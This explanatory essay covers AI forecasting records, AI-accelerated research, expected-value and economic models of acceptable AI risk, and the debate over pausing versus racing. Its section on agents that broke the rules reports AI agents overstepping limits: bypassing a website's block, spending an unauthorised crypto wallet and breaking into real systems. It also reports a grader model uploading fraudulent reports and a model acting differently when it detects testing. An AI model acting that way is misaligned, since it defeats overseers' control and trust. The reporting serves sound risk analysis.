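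The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were therefore closer on AI but further off on hydrogen, which is why the two groups' overall scores were level.

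The institute's standing panel of experts has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

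That miss was less bad than it looks. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that other leading models had already solved three between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The forecast for 2026 was still far off.

In 2025 the panel's median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and produced a machine-checked solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person roughly 4,000 years to read.

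The experts thought AI would probably do this by 2040, and it did, but surprisingly early. If the chance were the same each year, 60% over fifteen years would be about 6% a year, and AI succeeded after little more than one year. Anyone who expected the chance to grow as AI improved must have thought such an early success even less likely.

Some forecasters have done much better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

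| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
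| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people were far from a neutral sample. Most came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their success on the first two rows is a point in favour of people who expect fast progress. But within the group, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better overall than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone who correctly predicts next year's test scores may also misjudge how close those scores bring us to a machine that does every job.

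Forecasts of human-level AI have been less accurate, and the old ones erred in the opposite direction: they predicted it too early. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Some of the computer scientists Michie polled expected machines to match human intelligence by 1993, and others by 2023.

Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of human-level AI on sites such as Metaculus went from about fifty years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. They think the shift means more because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. That is partly right, but these forecasts aren't independent, since everyone who makes them is watching the same AI systems and reading the same news. They also point out that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from. People expected human-level AI too early for decades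 and have lately expected the steps towards it too late, so we can't tell from past errors which way to adjust today's dates.

### How much AI research AI can do

In mid-2026 a team that included Kapoor and Narayanan gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model is working with a kind of data it was not built for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* explains that an agent can't find the answer to an unpublished question online, and that the papers' own authors can judge the result better than an outside reviewer could. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented chips for experiments.

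The human authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6 and rejected both. One author described the experiments as "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the ones the human researchers had tried, but they tested them on small, hand-made datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours to explore and settled on a method after five. Both agents asked other AI systems for reviews, which found many of the faults the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing course, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

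The engineering went much better than people expected. The agents repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and needed help with only one software bug. Before the test, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about it thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, though a repeat of one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The most important limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research of this kind. If most of it comes from raising a known score by trial and error, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they can't write a good paper.

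Evidence from inside the companies suggests that this is happening. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They also report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work.

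Hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress, as OpenAI acknowledges. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously on any part of AI research that the company measured.

METR provides a more direct measure, estimating that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, without payment, and compared recent improvement on well-specified tasks with improvement from March 2024 to October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding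 Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR's view that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up is a guess, and outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR is more confident that extra computing power for training doesn't explain the change.

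A doubling of the pace is a large effect, but we can't infer from it whether an intelligence explosion is coming. In the growth model described earlier, a jump in research effort speeds up progress whether or not the feedback loop can sustain itself. To find out, we would need to see whether the pace keeps rising after research effort stops growing so quickly.

METR (2026) also tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but adds that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

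Both sides have been partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor said that real work would be harder for AI than tests, and the two rejected papers support them. AI has also sped up AI research, as others expected, even though agents still choose research directions badly. People disagree about whether agents will soon learn to choose well. The jump from 1% to 26% in six months is a reason to think they might, but "leading" a task that a person has chosen is different from knowing which task to choose.

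### Agents that broke the rules

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July was one of several incidents involving its agents. By the middle of October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

In one case, a government website blocked an agent's request for data. The agent got around the block and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds, although doubts about whether this was ethical had appeared several times in its written reasoning. Another agent needed to pay for something for a task and used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports.

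These cases resemble the specification gaming that researchers had warned about. Bengio suggests that automated graders in earlier training failed to notice cheating and so rewarded it, which makes an agent more likely to cheat again. The hospital case fits his explanation, since the grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct. The agents also took money and access they weren't supposed to have because these were useful for the task. That is instrumental convergence on a small scale, but these accounts don't show an agent with a long-term plan to gain power.

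Anthropic's models have misbehaved too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious.

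A faulty set-up doesn't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, and the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute tested the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so ordinary users would probably see such behaviour less often.

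Because of the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in September. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's reasoning claim by claim, arguing among other things that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm.

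In November Anthropic again gave a rating of "low", to Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported that in a deliberately weakened test environment, the new model used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement between closely related models, and the kind of correction that Pope and other optimists expect.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the model often detects when it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

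We can't tell how much safer the model is without knowing how often it recognised the scenarios in the weakened environment as tests, and how that changed its behaviour. Suppose it also recognised 43% of them and behaved perfectly in all of those. Its rate of misbehaviour in the rest would be 5.4% instead of 3.1%, still far below 39%. But if it recognised 95% of them instead, the rate in the rest would be 62%.

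People who aren't very worried can point out that all of this did little damage. Better access limits and properly isolated tests, which are ordinary engineering measures of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would have prevented many of the cases. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing. After the Hugging Face attack, it also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, despite commercial pressure.

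Pistillo and colleagues take the incidents as a warning about oversight and call them the first real-world series of "bounded" losses of control, meaning serious cases that people can still contain. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours, during which a more capable system could do a lot.

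The incidents are strong evidence against the claim that companies already have their agents under control. They are much weaker evidence about whether failures would grow into a catastrophe. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion in damage, and nothing so far has come close. The best crux from the adversarial collaboration was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. None of the cases described here shows all three.

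### What faster progress does to a risk estimate

Suppose someone accepts the expert panel's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. In 2025 this person thought there was a 20% chance of rapid progress. After the mathematical proofs and METR's report, they raise it to 60%. Their estimate of the risk changes like this:

Before: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%

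After: 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 6.8%

The risk nearly doubles. This simplified example leaves out everything between slow and rapid progress, and it assumes that recent events affect only the expected speed. If the incidents persuaded the same person that rapid progress carries a 15% risk, the total would be 9.8%. If better safeguards brought that risk down to 5%, the total would be 3.8%, close to the original figure.

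People with very different views of the danger can make the same change. The second and third rows below use invented figures for a sceptic and a worried person.

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Total with a 20% chance of rapid progress | Total with a 60% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel's medians | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Sceptic | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Worried person | 5% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

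Everyone's estimate roughly doubles, but the worried person's is still more than 150 times the sceptic's. Surprisingly fast progress is therefore a reason for nearly everyone to be more concerned, but it does little to show whose initial level of concern was right.

### Why good forecasts of AI are not good forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of long-term risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest, so accuracy on these questions gives little guidance about whose forecasts of extinction to trust. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and a longer record might still reveal a connection.

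There is also good reason to expect a weak connection, because a forecast of a test score depends mainly on how fast systems improve, while a forecast of catastrophe also depends on what goals those systems have, whether safeguards fail and how people respond. A gold medal in mathematics is almost no evidence about any of these. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration had already made this point about mathematical results.

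Even ordinary effects on the world are hard to predict from test scores. The 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey came very close to the actual FrontierMath score but predicted barely half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. They had underestimated how much models could help people without expert training.

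The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about which forecasters are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next year at 4% and a more sceptical one puts it at 0.01%. A year without a catastrophe is 96% likely on the first forecast and 99.99% likely on the second, so it favours the sceptic by only 1.04 to 1. Ten such years would favour the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1.

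More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. Others are about deaths in public health emergencies and from nuclear weapons, so they will test how well the same people forecast real harm, though not harm from AI.

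## How much concern a given probability justifies

Worried and sceptical forecasters who agreed on a probability could still disagree about what to do. One person might think that curing most diseases would justify a 10% chance of catastrophe. Another might find that risk outrageous, and a third might accept the figure but doubt that anything would lower it.

A simple way to judge a probability is to multiply it by the number of people who would die. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 2% chance with slow progress, and 10% with rapid progress, that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. A tenth of today's 8.2 billion people is 820 million, so:

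2% × 820 million = 16 million expected deaths

10% × 820 million = 82 million expected deaths

Both results are minimums, because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth.

Spread over the rest of the century, 82 million deaths come to about 1.1 million a year. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together killed more than twice that many people in 2023. So someone who accepts the panel's higher forecast but counts only this minimum number of deaths could reasonably care more about those three diseases.

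A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of one person in ten have the same expected toll among people alive today, but only the first could end human history. Many people think that difference matters, and this kind of average leaves it out. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) treats the two cases as equal in his models, but notes that people who see a difference might accept less risk.

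### What other industries tolerate

Safety regulators often set a limit on how likely an accident may be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Spread evenly up to 2100, a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 700 a year, and a 2% chance is about 1 in 3,700. Both exceed the limit for accidents killing 50 or more people, and an AI catastrophe would kill hundreds of millions. The comparison is loose, though, because engineers can base their estimates partly on records of how often valves and pumps fail, and nobody has such records for AI.

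Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion over a much shorter period. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The 272 experts judged 24 risks over five years, first assuming that nobody takes new precautions and then assuming that companies and governments take practical, affordable ones. These are some of the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome:

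| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. Saeri and colleagues write that this level would be intolerable under many systems for managing risk. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that it would also be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation.

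That is surely true of a million deaths, which the study counted as catastrophic. But it also counted $100 billion of financial loss, which a single hurricane can cause. The experts specialized in AI risk and rated only the risks they knew best, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be unusually worried. The percentages also can't be added together, because the risks overlap.

The limit on acceptable risk also depends on what people get in return. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American national security professionals how likely AI is to kill more than 10 million people before 2050. They also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. On the first question, 26% put the probability at 10% or more. On the second, 35% chose a figure below 1%,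 12% chose 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one.

Two of these professionals could therefore agree that the risk is 3% and draw opposite conclusions, because one would accept a 20% risk and the other would accept only a risk below 1%.

The survey's best-known result is that 61% rated the risk at or above their own limit. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, though the organisers' foreword calls it a majority of respondents. Of those 56, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The 61% is therefore 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. The organisers also recruited through their own professional networks, which may have attracted people who already consider AI important. But the answers may understate today's concern, because the survey closed before the summer's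 incidents with AI agents became public, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

Some people who want to slow AI down would still tolerate far more risk than any industrial regulator would. The economist Li Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a cap on the existential risk that each company may cause, with 1% a month as its example. One company at that cap for a year would create a risk of about 11%, and three companies would together create a risk of about 30%. The cap makes sense only to someone who thinks the current course is even more dangerous.

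### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones tries to work out how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run the AI.

American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six times yearly consumption, an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so society should continue. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

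If the risk is 2% a year instead, the loss is 12% from the beginning and society should never start. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, and a difference of one percentage point between them can change the answer.

With the 1% risk, the stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If someone's income doubles twice, the second doubling might improve their life as much as the first, half as much, or a quarter as much.

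| Each doubling is worth | Years of fast growth | Consumption rises | Total extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as the last one | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | by 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | by 27% | 2% |

So if two people agree on the growth and the danger, one might still accept a one in three chance of extinction and the other only one in fifty. The three rows correspond to values of 1, 2 and 3 for a number economists call gamma. Jones favours values above 1, because under his method a gamma of 1 would justify accepting almost any risk for infinite wealth, which he finds unappealing.

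The same reasoning implies that someone who can't afford decent food might reasonably accept more risk to double their income than a comfortable American would, because they would gain more from it. But an extinction risk falls on everybody, so people can't each choose their own level.

### Longer lives and future generations

In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk, which it either takes or refuses, instead of a yearly danger. If it refuses, growth stays at an ordinary 2% a year. Jones also supposes that AI might improve medicine enough to cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

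| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2, if life at today's level of consumption has a value of 6, no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven. But when later years are discounted, ordinary growth would provide half of that benefit anyway, which lowers the limit to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

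Longer lives make a much larger difference because extra consumption within a year adds less and less to a person's well-being, while extra years of life keep their value. The risk and the reward are also of the same kind, since society accepts some chance of early death in return for fewer deaths later. This supports the argument that delay leads to more deaths, and it means that someone who expects AI to cure most diseases should accept more risk than someone who expects only cheaper goods.

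Jones's model compares using AI now with never using it, so it doesn't show that society should accept a 29% risk today. He notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better than either. By his numbers, a year without the new medicine means one extra death for every 200 people. Counting only deaths among people alive now, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than roughly half a percentage point.

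Counting future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones counts them by giving later years more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the acceptable risk with a gamma of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of value. It approaches zero as the weight on the future increases. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

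The 91% limit is a good reason to distrust the model in extreme cases. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later year. With the weights he uses for this example, the future without AI is worth about as much as 180 years at a constant level of welfare, and the future with AI is worth 2,000. A 9% chance of 2,000 is roughly an even trade for a certain 180. A fall of half a percentage point in the death rate therefore makes the future eleven times as valuable. Few people would risk humanity's survival on the assumption of a fixed birth rate. In a simpler example, where longer lives only double the population, Jones gets a limit of 50%.

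### How much is safety worth?

Governments can choose how much to spend on making AI safer, even though most people have no say in whether it gets built. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value of a life that American agencies commonly use when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

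That is the value of removing the risk completely, which spending may not do. In his main example, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

This is a very large amount of money for a third of a percentage point, but that share of the American population is more than a million lives. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the COVID pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that the COVID response was the right size.

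The calculation counts only people alive today. If society also gives some weight to a future population the same size as the present one, the best amount rises to 29.5% of GDP.

Nobody knows the risk or how much spending would reduce it, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for both, including risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the simulations supported spending 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of them supported spending at least 1%, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

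In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was nothing. This happens when the risk is very small or the money does little good. If the other values in the main example stay the same, spending stops being worthwhile once the ten-year risk falls to around 0.3%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% for the whole century, so by this calculation they should spend nothing, while the concerned group, at 20%, should spend a great deal.

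But the model assumes that the first billion dollars is equally effective whatever people buy with it. In practice, some precautions are much cheaper than others for the protection they give, so even a sceptic who would never pay 15% of GDP might support the cheap ones.

### Can numbers without data guide policy?

All these calculations start from a guessed probability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. Averaging many experts' guesses doesn't help if none of the experts has relevant evidence. Shendruk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone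 else's.

The objection is also political. If a government restricts a technology because an expert put the risk at 10%, it has no track record to point to when a citizen puts the risk at 0.01%. The citizen can't check the expert's reasoning against past results, and would have to accept a real loss because of the expert's reputation. The problem is worse because estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked, as in the survey where a different format lowered the public's answer by a factor of 750,000.

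The objection holds for precise uses of these numbers. For example, a legal cap of 1% existential risk a month would require assessors to measure a risk nobody can measure, and two honest assessors could differ by a factor of a hundred.

But the lack of a reliable number doesn't make the risk small. A government that allows development to continue is also acting on a judgement about the danger, even if it never writes down a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their case for resilience, and Jones, in his simulations, look for measures that make sense across a range of assumptions, though Jones's range of 0% to 2% is itself a guess.

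Some rules can be justified without estimating a probability, so people who disagree completely about p(doom) can still support the same ban. In the national security survey, 96% of respondents wanted humans, not AI, to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions should be off-limits may be more urgent than agreeing on an acceptable level of risk.

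### Tiny chances of vast losses

Suppose the future could contain a million billion people. A one in a billion chance of losing it would then amount to a million expected deaths, and a government might feel obliged to spend trillions of dollars to prevent it. Anyone could demand the same for any imagined disaster by making the possible loss large enough, so this reasoning is useless as a guide. The precautions might also have a similarly tiny chance of causing a disaster, and nobody could say which chance was larger.

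This is a serious problem for arguments that depend on enormous future populations. It is a much weaker objection to concern about AI in general, because most of the disputed probabilities are not tiny. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 830, and people routinely insure against less likely events.

Counting only people alive today also prevents the runaway result. Members of the public who answered in odds gave a median chance of 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI by 2100. Multiplied by 8.2 billion people, that is about 270 expected deaths over the rest of the century, which would justify very little concern. A probability of 0.12% gives almost 10 million expected deaths. The case for taking AI risk seriously at the probabilities most experts give therefore doesn't depend on counting future generations, though the case for making it humanity's top priority might.

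### If nothing useful can be done

A high probability is a reason to act only if action would lower it. Someone could put the risk at 50% and still have no reason to spend money on it if spending wouldn't reduce it, just as a town can't do much about a distant star that might explode. Fear can also make people miserable and push governments into expensive gestures. On this view, people should argue about how well precautions work rather than about p(doom).

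In Jones's model, the best amount to spend depends on how much of the risk spending can remove. It is 15.8% of GDP if spending can remove half the risk, 5.9% if it can remove a fifth, and zero if it can remove only a tenth.

The claim that nothing would help is the weak point. The experts in the Delphi study thought practical precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by nearly half. That is only their opinion, and they probably had different precautions in mind, because the study didn't specify them. But the claim that nothing would help has no better evidence. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Because the possible loss is so large, it is worth paying to find out how much such work would help.

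The objection also applies only to attempts to make AI safer as companies build it. Even if safety research were useless, people could still delay the most dangerous systems or decide not to build them.

### Different policies for the same concern

Spending on safety research is the most direct response, and Jones raises the idea of funding it with a tax on AI chips. The money would be well spent if research reduces the danger quickly, but mostly wasted if the hard problems can't be solved in time. Money alone may not be enough, because safety researchers need the same chips that companies use to serve customers and train stronger models.

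Resilience, the approach Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, suits people who worry most about criminals and hostile governments. The national security professionals fit that description, since 72% of them placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, while 39% placed the gradual handover of human control to AI there. Better defences would protect less against a superintelligent system that could find ways around them.

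The July 2026 employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,171 signatories from competing companies, including Amodei. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The case for starting now is that it may be too late once the danger is obvious. The proposal's weakness is that it doesn't specify when anyone should use the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

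Amodei has since slowed AI development at his own company, Anthropic, a little. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Smaller-scale research continues.

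Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay therefore gains almost no time, but it could still be useful if Anthropic fixes serious weaknesses during those weeks or if rivals follow its example. After earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

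In Gan's model, a longer delay could achieve much more because AI companies' computing power keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, a company that waits a year has four times as much. It can then follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In Gan's main example, a plan of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

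But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the model shows how much a delay helps in the view of someone who is already extremely worried. For someone who starts at 1%, the same delay can't reduce the risk by more than one percentage point. The plan also depends on the productivity of safety research. In the same example, if that research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep the monthly risk under the cap and finish within a year of the original schedule.

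### The case against slowing down

A slower schedule can be more dangerous if people don't use the extra time to improve safety. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having the current one in use. A pause postpones the first danger but adds months of the second. Each month of delay could also lead to the deaths of people whom AI medicine would have saved.

The most common objection to stopping is that somebody else will go ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as arguing that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. Companies make the same argument about each other.

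Someone can hold this view and also believe the risk is high. In the national security survey, some respondents wanted to win the race, and others wanted to move resources into something like arms control, even if that meant weaker AI.

Roussel and colleagues reply that racing isn't always in a country's own interest. In a simplified version of their model, two equally strong countries each value winning safely at 1 and losing at 0. Racing brings a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it will almost certainly win unless there is a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm a catastrophe would do to it. Pausing is better when a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

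Extinction would surely pass that test, but a government that thinks the disaster would be recoverable, or fears defeat almost as much as extinction, could accept the same 15% and still race. Even if two governments both prefer a joint pause, one that pauses while the other races can't remove the danger and only gives up its chance of winning. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and according to the employees' statement, the world doesn't yet have the tools to pace AI development deliberately.
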